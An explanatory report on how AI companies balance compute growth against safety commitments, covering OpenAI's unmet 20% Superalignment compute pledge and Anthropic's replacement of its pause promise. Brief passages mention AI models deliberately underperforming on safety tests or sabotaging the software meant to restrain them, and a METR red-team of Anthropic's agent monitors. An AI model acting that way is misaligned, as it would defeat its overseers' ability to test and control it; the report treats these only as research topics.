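# How AI companies balance compute expansion against safety and responsible deployment under outside scrutiny

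## What compute expansion and safety work demand of an AI company

A handful of companies train the most capable AI models: OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google DeepMind; Meta; and xAI, which makes Grok and is now part of Elon Musk's SpaceX. All of them are adding computing capacity very fast, and all have promised in published policies to test their models for dangerous abilities and hold back any model whose risks they cannot control. Expansion and safety work draw on the same chips, people, time and money. Legislators, investors, people who live near data centres and other outsiders now watch how the companies choose between the two.

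### What compute is for

Compute is the processing capacity that companies use to train and run AI models. Analysts count it in chips, usually converted into the equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip from 2022. They also measure it by the electric power a data centre can draw, or in arithmetic operations (FLOP). The size of a training run is the total FLOP it uses.

A frontier model, one at or near the highest level of capability reached so far, goes through two main stages of training. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict text and other data. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks such as programming problems and earns a reward for good results. Companies also need compute for inference, which is running the finished model for customers or their own staff. Research experiments use compute too, including small-scale trial runs,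 producing synthetic training data, and testing ideas that don't work out.

Pretraining shows most clearly why more compute has produced more capable models. It takes roughly six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (word fragment) of training data. Doubling both parameters and tokens therefore takes four times the compute, and it reduces the model's prediction errors by an amount the developer can estimate in advance. Better prediction has improved coding, mathematics and many other abilities, but nobody can forecast as precisely which abilities will appear at which size, which is one reason to test for dangerous ones. Extra compute also allows more attempts in reinforcement learning, longer reasoning when a model answers a question, and more experiments to find better methods.

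Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, with only about a tenth going to the final training runs of models it released. The shares were 12% at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax, two smaller Chinese companies. These are shares of spending, and experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the actual computation. Still, if most research compute goes to experiments, a safety team that needs chips is competing mostly with other teams' experiments, and managers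 can reallocate chips between them from week to week.

### How fast companies are adding it

Much of the money comes from Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. A decade ago their combined capital spending was $31 billion a year, according to Bloomberg figures cited in Axios' *The AI investment surge is getting even bigger* (2026). For 2025, Bloomberg put the total at $359 billion, while the Financial Times put it at about $410 billion, as cited in Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion*. Companies define capital spending differently, and some leave out finance leases, as Epoch AI noted in *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release*, so totals vary by source.

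The four companies' spending plans for 2026, as given to investors in October, total $720–740 billion. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) includes SpaceX and puts the total at as much as $828 billion. The company-by-company figures below, in billions of dollars, come from Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective* and Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). They include some spending unrelated to AI; Amazon's cloud business, for instance, accounted for 72% of the company's total in 2025.

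| Company | 2025 (Platformonomics) | Planned for 2026, as of October (Fitzgerald) |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 134.7 | 220 |
| Google | 91.5 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | 118 | 170 |
| Meta | 72.2 | 135–145 |
| Total | 416 | 720–740 |

The spending has begun to exceed the cash that even these companies bring in. Amazon, Google and Meta all had negative free cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, and the four companies' combined free cash flow over twelve months was $62 billion, down 70% from a year earlier. Fitzgerald still thinks spending of a trillion dollars is likely in 2027, barring some serious "pacing", the current word for deliberately slowing frontier development, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up.

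A one-gigawatt data centre costs about $38 billion up front, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. OpenAI, the only frontier developer to have disclosed its power capacity over several years, had about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025, enough for some 1.5 million American homes. Its computing power grew faster than its electricity use because newer chips do more work per watt. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, to the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s. Google DeepMind had perhaps 1.6 million by then, though the margin of error is wide enough that it may have had more than OpenAI. Anthropic had about 1.2 million, Meta's frontier laboratory 1 million and xAI 0.6 million. OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between research and inference.

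The world's stock of AI compute grew about threefold in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15–20% of it at the end of that year. If they hold a fifth and keep quadrupling their compute each year while the world's stock triples, their share will double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. After that, they could grow no faster than the chip industry, and continuing to quadruple would require the world's capital spending on AI to more than double every year. Epoch AI considers that feasible only if AI itself dramatically speeds up economic growth. The present rate of expansion is therefore probably temporary, which gives each company a reason to secure capacity early.

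### Where expansion and safety compete

AI chips are still scarce despite the rush to buy them. Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, told investors in spring 2026 that the company expected to stay short of capacity through at least the end of the year, as Tom's Hardware reported, and the hourly price of renting AI chips rose by around 30% in the first months of 2026. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) also reported that the industry could not buy enough compute to meet demand, even at record spending. Safety researchers use the same chips to run a model through thousands of test tasks, train experimental models to misbehave so that they can study the results, and operate monitors that check a model's traffic for signs of misuse. The monitors take up inference capacity for as long as the model is on sale. Staff are scarce too, since engineers who can run large experiments on frontier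 models are useful in both safety work and model development.

AI companies can get more chips more easily than they can get more time. A company that holds back a finished model for further testing loses part of its lead, and leads are short. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the best open-weight model (one that anybody can download and run) six to seven months behind the closed frontier in cyber capabilities in October 2026. Two extra months on safeguards would use up nearly a third of that lead, and direct rivals' closed models are usually closer behind. Time pressure also affects capability work. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, and Epoch AI thinks the company probably passed up a larger run because it would have taken longer under heavy market pressure. A company that shortens training to release a model sooner has the same motive to shorten testing.

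AI companies also need revenue to pay for compute, much of which they rent on contracts that run for years. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026), a tally by a small trade outlet that takes contracts at face value, puts OpenAI's contracts at $730 billion and Anthropic's at $672 billion. Some of the contracts, including Anthropic's with Google, Amazon and Microsoft, require minimum payments whether or not the buyer uses the compute. Most of OpenAI's cancellation terms are unknown. OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025 on revenue of $13 billion, according to Financial Times figures cited in Stan's *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (2026). Stan's *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (2026) reports that the company's forecast of its future compute bill then rose from about $600 billion in February 2026 to $856 billion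 in July. Under arrangements like these, a company that delays a release loses sales while still owing the payments. The need for revenue is probably the strongest of the four pressures, and the one that grows with every new contract.

The last is management attention, which outsiders can hardly measure, though they can see how few people make the decisions. Under OpenAI's safety policy, the chief executive or a designee decides whether to deploy a model, after advice from an internal safety group, and may accept any remaining risk. Under the Anthropic policy in force in 2025, the chief executive and one other officer could approve temporary substitutes for required safeguards. Both chief executives also raise money and negotiate for chips.

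### The case that the two aims support each other

Anthropic in particular has long argued that a company needs frontier models in order to study their dangers. Some of the behaviour that worries researchers appears only in capable systems. A weak model cannot deliberately underperform on a safety test, or sabotage the software meant to restrain it, in any way worth studying. Alignment methods, which aim to make a model act as its developers intend and stay responsive to human oversight, may also work on a small model but fail on a large one. On this view, expansion provides the models that safety researchers need to study, and the resulting revenue funds their research.

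The argument is sound on access, but it is weaker support for the claim that a safety-minded company must build the next model quickly, or must be the one to build it at all. In March 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and had found several new vulnerabilities. METR needed a frontier company's systems and consent for that work, but it did not need to own a data centre.

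A second argument is that customers, especially businesses, pay for models they can trust with their data and reputation. This argument is strongest for harms the customer would notice. The safety policy of Cohere, a Canadian company that sells mainly to businesses, concentrates on malware, insecure code and discriminatory outputs, all of which a corporate buyer would complain about. A buyer has much less reason to pay extra to prevent strangers from using the same model to build a weapon, and companies wrote most of their frontier safety policies for risks of that kind.

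### What a safety framework contains

A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. Anthropic piloted the first in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to write one, and four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve had published one. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve.

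Nine of them have capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards. The most common thresholds cover biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Automating AI research could lead to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors with little or no human input. OpenAI has two levels, "High" and "Critical". For biology and chemistry, a model reaches High if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, and Critical if, for instance, it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. OpenAI promises adequate safeguards before deploying a model that reaches High, and also during development if a model reaches Critical, even if it doesn't plan to release that model.

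Eleven of the twelve policies cover the security of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without any of the company's protections. Google DeepMind recommends a security level for each threshold, including a high one for models that could automate AI research. It adds that the whole field would have to adopt that level together, which implies that one company cannot bear the cost alone.

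All twelve companies describe deployment safeguards. They train models to refuse harmful requests, filter inputs and outputs, watch accounts for misuse, and sometimes release a model to trusted users first. Many also publish their test results in a system card, a safety report on a particular model.

A framework could cost a company most through its conditions for halting. METR found conditions for stopping deployment in nine of twelve policies and for stopping development in eight. G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, undertakes to pause further development of a model that it cannot secure to the required level. Microsoft says it will pause both development and deployment if it finds a risk that it cannot sufficiently reduce. For deployment, xAI requires a model to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and to be dishonest less than half the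 time on a test called MASK, which is not a demanding standard. Google DeepMind can judge its security adequate if it matches what others apply to similar models. In nearly every case the company itself decides whether it has met the condition, and all twelve policies allow for revision, so a company that finds a promise too expensive can change it.

### Who watches, and what they can compel

Legislators can compel the most from AI companies. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework, and the EU places duties on developers whose models exceed a training compute threshold. Regulators can then demand information and impose penalties, within the powers and staff the law gives them. A court can order a company to hand over documents, stop an activity or pay damages, but only after someone with the right to sue does so.

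Investors can refuse to buy shares or to lend. Securities law also forces a company to disclose a great deal once it seeks a stock market listing. AIStockWire could read the cancellation terms of Anthropic's contracts in a filing, whereas OpenAI had filed nothing in public. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that companies in the Nasdaq 100 index lost more than $1 trillion in market value on October 30, 2026, partly because investors were concerned about the cash being spent on AI. Such pressure may slow construction, but it may also push a company to sell its models sooner.

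Local residents have no say over models, but a data centre needs land, power, water and permits. Residents can press officials to refuse these, vote on a project where the law allows it, or sue over pollution and noise.

Independent evaluators cannot compel AI companies to do anything. METR has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, which also give it access to their models and credits to run them. An embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with employee-like access inside a company, sees more, but also needs the company's permission. An evaluator's leverage is that it can publish an unfavourable report or decline to work with the company again.

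The press cannot demand documents from a private company either, though it often gets them. OpenAI's revised compute forecast, for example, became public after reporters obtained an investor presentation or heard it described. Many such disclosures begin with a company's own staff, who know the most and also take the greatest risk. Employees cannot order a pause, but they can object internally, take their concerns to a regulator or a journalist, or resign. A company that depends on a few hundred hard-to-replace researchers has to take resignations seriously.

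## OpenAI's promise of a fifth of its compute for safety research

In July 2023 OpenAI promised to set aside part of its compute for research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Ten months later the two researchers leading that work resigned, and one of them said publicly that his team had struggled to get enough compute. OpenAI gave itself four years, so the promise formally runs until July 2027.

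### The wording

OpenAI made the promise in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), written by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of the company and its chief scientist at the time, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. The two were to lead a new team called Superalignment. They thought superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, could arrive within the decade, and they wrote that nobody yet knew how to control it. They planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as good as a human one, then run it on vast amounts of compute. OpenAI would dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to this work.

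The words "to date" limited the promise to a fifth of the compute OpenAI had in July 2023, however large the company later became. Most people soon left those words out when they described the promise. Leike wrote on Twitter that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI* (2023). Many readers took the promise to mean a continuing fifth of all the compute OpenAI had.

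"Secured" is unclear too. It could mean only chips already running, or also capacity under contract for later years. If OpenAI had already contracted for most of the compute it expected to use through 2027, a fifth of its secured compute would have been close to a fifth of that total. The company gave no chip count or dollar amount that would clarify this.

It is also unclear who was to receive the compute. The opening paragraph introduces the team and dedicates the 20% to "this effort". Later, OpenAI calls the team its main research bet but expects many other teams to contribute. It also describes its work on the safety of current products such as ChatGPT as separate and additional, which suggests that product safety was not supposed to count towards the 20%, although OpenAI itself would decide what counted.

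### A fixed amount in a growing company

If OpenAI had 100 units of compute in July 2023, its total grew fourfold each year, and safety research stayed at 20 units, the safety share after *t* years would be 20% divided by 4 to the power *t*.

| | Total compute | Share if safety keeps 20 units | Units needed for a continuing fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | 100 | 20% | 20 |
| July 2024 | 400 | 5% | 80 |
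| July 2025 | 1,600 | 1.25% | 320 |
| July 2026 | 6,400 | 0.31% | 1,280 |
| July 2027 | 25,600 | 0.08% | 5,120 |

If OpenAI's compute grew smoothly, the fixed amount would be about 0.4% of all the compute it used over the four years. A fifth of its compute throughout that period would be 46 times as much.

The table uses Epoch AI's estimated growth rate for 2024 and 2025, starting from the equivalent of about 100,000 H100 chips at the end of 2023. A fifth of that is 20,000 chips, or 5% of the total at the end of 2024 and 1.2% a year later. The table also assumes that "secured" means chips in operation and that safety researchers get their full amount from the first day, and it measures compute in processing power. Measured in electric power, OpenAI's capacity only tripled each year, so the safety share would fall more slowly, to 6.7% and then 2.2%. The last row is the least certain, because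 OpenAI's own forecasts suggest somewhat slower growth by 2027.

The original promise was still large. The team had about 25 members when it closed, so 20,000 chips would have been 800 per member.

### What the team received

Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that the team never received close to that share, citing half a dozen anonymous people familiar with its work. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and the team's regular allocation was far below a fifth of the company's July 2023 compute. Researchers could request extra "flex" capacity between budget meetings, but managers routinely turned the team down. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. The team published experiments in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control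 a stronger one, but one source said that lack of compute had blocked its more ambitious ideas.

According to the same source, OpenAI never told the team how it would calculate the 20%. The promise could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1–2% a year for three years with most of the compute coming in the fourth.

There is a reasonable case for that last schedule, since the plan called for most of the compute once an automated researcher existed, and 25 people might well have wasted 20,000 chips in their first year. But a late schedule doesn't explain why OpenAI was refusing the team's requests for much less than that.

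Kahn's sources disagreed about the cause of the shortage. Five said access got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever, then a board member, voted to dismiss Sam Altman, the chief executive. Altman returned within days, but Sutskever left the board and never came back to work. The team lost the only person with enough standing to argue for its budget. Another source said the shortage had existed from the start. In both accounts, the team's compute depended on what its leaders could negotiate internally, which a public promise might have been expected to prevent.

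Sutskever and Leike both left in mid-May 2024. Leike wrote on X that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". The same day, Goldman (2024) relayed a Bloomberg report that OpenAI had dissolved the team and would fold its work into other research. By late August, Fortune (2024) had listed eight more departures, including that of John Schulman, another co-founder. In September, William Saunders (2024), a former OpenAI researcher, testified to the Senate that the team's leaders and many of its key researchers had resigned "after struggling to get the resources they needed". Saunders and Leike said on the record what Kahn's sources said only anonymously. None of them published the allocation figures, so the size of the shortfall is unknown, but there is strong evidence that it was large.

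### How OpenAI answered

OpenAI did not respond to Kahn before publication. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, had replied to Leike on X, thanking him and describing a different approach to safety, with more testing of models under development and less theoretical work on future ones. That may be a sensible research strategy, but it is also a reason to spend the compute on something other than what OpenAI announced in 2023.

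In a July 2024 letter, five US senators asked OpenAI whether it planned to honour its commitment to dedicate "20 percent of its computing resources" to safety research, and what steps it was taking (Office of Senator Brian Schatz, 2024). They requested the actual percentage only if the answer was no.

Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, replied that OpenAI would uphold the promise over multiple years, and Altman posted that the company was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to "safety efforts across the entire company", as NDTV (2024) reported. Kwon's letter kept the restriction to compute that OpenAI "had secured" by July 2023, while Altman's post left it out. On the assumptions above, the amounts of compute promised in the two versions differ by a factor of 16 by July 2025.

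Both men also said that the promise had covered the whole company from the beginning. The 2023 text partly supports them, because OpenAI wrote that it expected many teams to contribute. But OpenAI described the safety of existing products as extra, so the text doesn't support counting that work. Under a definition that broad, and because the amount was fixed in 2023, OpenAI could meet the promise today with well under 1% of its compute, and may well have done so already.

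Outside pressure achieved more on OpenAI's agreements with departing staff. Kahn's sources had insisted on anonymity partly because OpenAI made departing staff sign agreements that let it take back their vested shares if they criticised the company. After the news site Vox revealed the terms, Altman said he had not known of the clause, OpenAI had never enforced it, and the company would change its paperwork. In its reply to the senators, OpenAI promised not to enforce the non-disparagement agreements, except mutual ones. The change did not require OpenAI to give up any chips, but it made it easier for former staff to speak about how the company used them.

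### What companies disclose now

Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that safety work took about 6% of its research and development compute between 13 and 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Research driven by AI systems themselves took about 12%. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out three things the public could track, including how a company allocates its compute.

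The 6% figure is Anthropic's own estimate for a single week, and one large training run starting or ending could change it considerably. It is also a share of research compute only. If Anthropic divided its chips about evenly between research and inference, as OpenAI did in 2025, 6% of research compute would be 3% of the total. That is a larger share than OpenAI's fixed amount would be by now, but far below a continuing fifth.

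Comparisons between companies are harder still, because each can choose what to count. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives an invented example of a company that uses 64% of its compute to improve capabilities, 4% for research with minimal effect on capabilities, and 4% for classifiers that watch customers' traffic for misuse. The rest goes to serving customers or sits idle. Such a company could truthfully report that safety research takes 4% of its total compute, 6% of its research compute, or 8% of the total if it includes the classifiers.

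Research that serves both safety and capabilities widens the range. Teaching a model to follow instructions more reliably is alignment work, and it also makes a better product. Dean and Larsen would count anything with a capability benefit as capabilities research, whereas a company that wanted a high safety figure would count it as safety research. Security adds little to either figure, since its burden is probably mostly staff time and slower work. Counting staff instead of compute could change the result, since Anthropic's transfer of employees to safety work, for example, could raise safety's share of headcount without changing its share of chips.

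OpenAI estimated in August 2026 that new safety monitoring adds about 20% to compute, according to *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026). That compute goes to monitoring models as they train and work, not to the research Sutskever and Leike had planned to do with the 20% OpenAI promised.

### What a checkable promise would need

A promise of a fifth of OpenAI's compute first requires a definition of the total. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) distinguishes the compute a developer uses from the compute it owns, since some developers mainly rent from cloud companies. Microsoft also runs OpenAI models for its own cloud customers. Epoch AI estimates that including those chips would raise OpenAI's 2025 total by around 25%, and possibly by as much as 50%. A promise could reasonably include or exclude them, but the choice has to be explicit.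 The total also needs a common unit, because a company with several generations of chips can change the percentage by counting chips instead of processing power.

A schedule would have helped the Superalignment team most. OpenAI already reassessed compute every quarter, so it could have promised a minimum for each quarter and published the result. The team could then have pointed to a specific missed target by the end of 2023, while its leaders were still at the company.

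Dean and Larsen propose that companies log every job with its chip-hours, chip type and owner, sort the jobs into categories, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. Each report would also describe about 30 projects other than capabilities research, picked at random with odds proportional to the compute they use. This would make it harder for companies to pass off product development as safety work. A third-party auditor would check the totals, and false reports would carry legal consequences, at first through the safety framework that California requires and later through financial disclosures.

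Dean and Larsen designed the method to verify limits on the compute used for AI research, and such limits give companies strong reasons to cheat. They think the basic version would not be reliable under those incentives, but that extra measures could reduce the error to about 6%. If that means six percentage points of total compute, the error could be larger than a company's entire safety budget. A promised minimum for safety is easier to check, because the auditor only has to confirm that enough genuine safety projects exist and can ask the company to show them.

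Auditors with the necessary access have begun work. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access. Anthropic cites commercially sensitive compute information as an example of what it can show evaluators but cannot publish, and it plans to have them monitor its compute allocation, among other measures. An auditor could confirm the percentage of compute that goes to safety research without revealing how many chips that represents.

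The first results show that a company can still withhold important evidence. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose that there were redactions, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust. For a compute promise, the agreement with the auditor would need to bar the company from redacting the percentage and the definitions behind it.

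OpenAI brought in embedded assessors from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce in November 2026. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, they assess model alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems. Checking whether OpenAI kept its 2023 promise would be additional work, but fairly little if the company still has its quarterly compute budgets.

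## Anthropic drops its promise to pause training

Two months after OpenAI promised a fifth of its compute to safety research, Anthropic promised to stop training more capable models if its safeguards fell behind. It withdrew that promise on 24 February 2026, having never paused training under it. The new policy requires Anthropic to publish much more about the risks of its models, but allows it to continue training them when it cannot keep those risks low.

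### The promise of 2023

Version 1.0 of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. ASL-2 covered the models of the time. A model that substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse would need ASL-3 protections, including much stronger security against theft. Anthropic would define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. In the central clause, which Mowshowitz quotes in a later blog post, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic promised to pause scaling or delay releases if it became able to build more capable models before it could meet the safety requirements for them.

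The promise had an exception from the start. Version 1.0 let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for instance if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. Version 2.0, in October 2024, widened the exception. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent protection. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk, including the risk from its own models, and press the US government to regulate.

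Anthropic also eased some of its detailed rules, according to its change log (Anthropic, 2026). Version 2.0 lengthened one of the intervals between full rounds of testing from three months to six, after the company finished its latest round three days late. Version 2.1 dropped a commitment to define the tests for the next safety level before building models at the current one. Version 2.2, on 14 May 2025, excluded sophisticated insiders from the potential thieves that ASL-3 security had to stop, and Anthropic activated ASL-3 protections later that month. The company argued that the weapons risk came mainly from large numbers of users getting past a model's safeguards, and much less from a few employees able to steal the weights.

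By early 2026 Anthropic's models were close to the policy's next thresholds. One of these, AI R&D-4, was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. On 10 February the company decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached it, but said that ruling out the threshold was getting harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. It replaced the policy two weeks later.

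### What version 3.0 requires

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks every frontier developer should do. In the table, Security Level 4 is a standard from the research organisation RAND for protecting model weights from state-level attackers.

| Capability threshold | What Anthropic will do alone | What it recommends to the whole industry |
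|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic technical training to make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | A strong argument that misuse or stolen weights will not make catastrophe significantly more likely |
| Helping expert teams to make new types | Extend ASL-3 protections to more uses; propose policies to governments | The same argument for well-resourced attackers, probably with Security Level 4 |
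| Having enough access and ability to sabotage, say, the training of later models | Describe the models' abilities, tendencies and monitoring | A strong argument that the models will not carry out such sabotage |
| Automating or dramatically accelerating AI research | Pursue ambitious security research, log all critical development work, assess alignment, publish externally reviewed findings | A strong argument covering hostile states, the company's own staff and misaligned models, probably with Security Level 4 |

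The old policy presented parts of the right-hand column as Anthropic's own obligations, but the company now says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It kept several internal duties: a Responsible Scaling Officer oversees the policy, staff can report violations anonymously, and an outside firm checks about once a year whether Anthropic followed its own procedures. Anthropic also may not use non-disparagement agreements to stop former staff from raising safety concerns. OpenAI's old exit agreements had discouraged former staff from raising such concerns.

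Anthropic's main new duty is to produce a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers every publicly available model, plus internal models that pose significantly greater risks. In it, Anthropic must explain why it thinks the benefits of continuing justify the remaining risk. If Anthropic relies on the argument that rivals would create the danger anyway, it must compare its safeguards with theirs and describe what it has done to seek regulation. In that case, the report needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and help choose its board. Otherwise, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide.

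These reports do contain admissions a company might prefer to avoid. In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argues that severe undetected misalignment is very unlikely. But it judges that if such misalignment did exist throughout a model's behaviour, the company would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm from it.

The Frontier Safety Roadmap is a public list of safety goals with target dates, and Anthropic grades its own progress. One goal was to develop an internal method for finding ways past its chemical and biological weapons filters, and for that method to match everything found by participants in its public bug bounty. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) marks this goal as completed on 6 October, almost three months early. The company built an automated attacker and compared its results with those of bounties run on its biological weapons filters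 between April and September. This was real safety engineering with a fairly clear test, but if Anthropic had missed the target, it would only have had to disclose that.

Anthropic must get outside review of a Risk Report only when the report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the threshold for automating AI research, and the public version omits information that a reader needs to judge the risk. The reviewer cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, receives an almost unredacted copy of the report, and publishes its criticism.

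Appendix A contains what remains of Anthropic's duty to stop. If Anthropic has or will imminently have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if every competitor with such a model can make that argument and Anthropic's own protections are weaker. Under a third clause, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match any better safeguard that a rival has introduced at comparable or lower cost, but it does not commit to a delay. None of these commitments covers a close race against a careless rival, which is the situation Anthropic says it is preparing for.

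### Changes since February

Anthropic issued four more versions by July. Version 3.1, in April, added that the company remained free to pause in cases Appendix A did not cover and "would strongly consider" doing so. Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an external review of any Risk Report, to approve or reject the reviewers, and to receive regular briefings. This increased outside control, because the trust can now request reviews that the narrow rule would not require. But the board has to consult the trust about changes to the policy without needing its approval, so the trustees could not have blocked version 3.0 and have no power to block later versions.

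Version 3.3 changed the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. A model now reaches the threshold if it can replace one of the few hundred world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. Under version 3.4, at least 200 staff must see an unredacted Risk Report, down from everyone with regular clearance. Anthropic (2026) still listed 3.4 as the current version on 2 December.

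Anthropic changed its threshold for automating AI research twice. Version 3.0 set it at the ability to compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one, which could have meant doubling either researchers' productivity or the pace of progress. Version 3.1 specified the pace of progress, a much higher bar. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives an example in which compute and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling that pace would mean an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in a year. Under the same version, the threshold would not be met if AI tools sped up research dramatically but other factors slowed it enough to keep overall progress flat. This is because Anthropic wants to detect the start of runaway acceleration, and it considers a flat trend evidence against that.

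Anthropic concluded that it had met the threshold anyway. In a securities filing on 10 November 2026, it said it based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected of future models (quoted in Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). A day earlier, it had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had probably not crossed the threshold by itself. Under version 3.4, neither finding triggers an automatic pause. The old policy would have required a pause after the equivalent finding, unless Anthropic could protect its model weights from state-backed thieves.

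### Karnofsky's argument

Holden Karnofsky worked with METR in 2023 to develop the idea of responsible scaling policies, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the rewrite of its policy. His *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) gives a much fuller defence of the rewrite than the policy itself. He thinks the pause commitment was a design mistake and says he is excited by its replacement.

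Karnofsky's central claim is that if one company paused alone, rivals not far behind would treat the pause as an opportunity, use it to raise money and recruit, and build the same capabilities with weaker protections. The company that paused would lose its access to frontier models for safety research and much of its influence on policy. He adds that a company that is winning is more credible when it proposes that everybody slow down.

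Karnofsky doubts that a pause would alarm governments into acting, which might otherwise make it worthwhile. His reason is that a company can be in a "grey zone" where it cannot show that a model is safe but also cannot convince others that it is dangerous. Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the weapons risk was low. Nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. If it had stopped training in May 2025, it would have had little evidence to show a sceptical legislator, and would have been less credible the next time it raised an alarm.

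Karnofsky also argues that the rules distorted safety work. To meet the ASL-3 security standard, Anthropic concentrated on protecting model weights, particularly by limiting how fast data could leave its network, perhaps at the expense of many duller improvements that would have helped against more kinds of attack. The next security level looked unreachable. Anthropic's leaders thought their models might well cross the relevant thresholds within two years, but RAND considers its own highest security level currently impossible. Staff could either pursue projects that were unlikely to succeed or make small improvements and hope the deadline never came. The policy had worked well when the target was difficult but achievable. Karnofsky credits it with making Anthropic's models much harder to trick into helping with weapons, which required co-operation from teams across the company that had other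 priorities.

The most serious distortion was in risk assessment. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could have forced a ruinous pause, so Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that it had not. He does not think Anthropic made unreasonable calls as a result. That pressure is awkward for an employee to disclose, and it is the hardest part of his case to dismiss. In November, Anthropic declared a threshold met once doing so no longer required it to stop, which is at least consistent with his account. But the same pressure is a reason to let an outsider decide when a model has crossed a threshold, and Anthropic still makes that decision under version 3.4.

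### When pausing alone makes sense

An invented example shows how much depends on the assumptions. Company A takes catastrophic risk seriously and company B ignores it. Working at the frontier is worth 4 points to either company in revenue, research and influence. If only one company pauses, it loses a further 2 points to the other. A counts the risk from one frontier developer with inadequate safeguards as a loss of 10 points. A second adds only 1 more, because the danger already exists. Each cell gives A's result, then B's.

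| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 0, 0 | −12, 6 |
| A continues | −4, −2 | −7, 4 |

B does better by continuing, whatever A does. A then gets −12 if it pauses and −7 if it continues. By pausing, it gives up 6 points of revenue and influence and removes 1 point of risk. This is a simplified version of Karnofsky's position, and he is right on these numbers.

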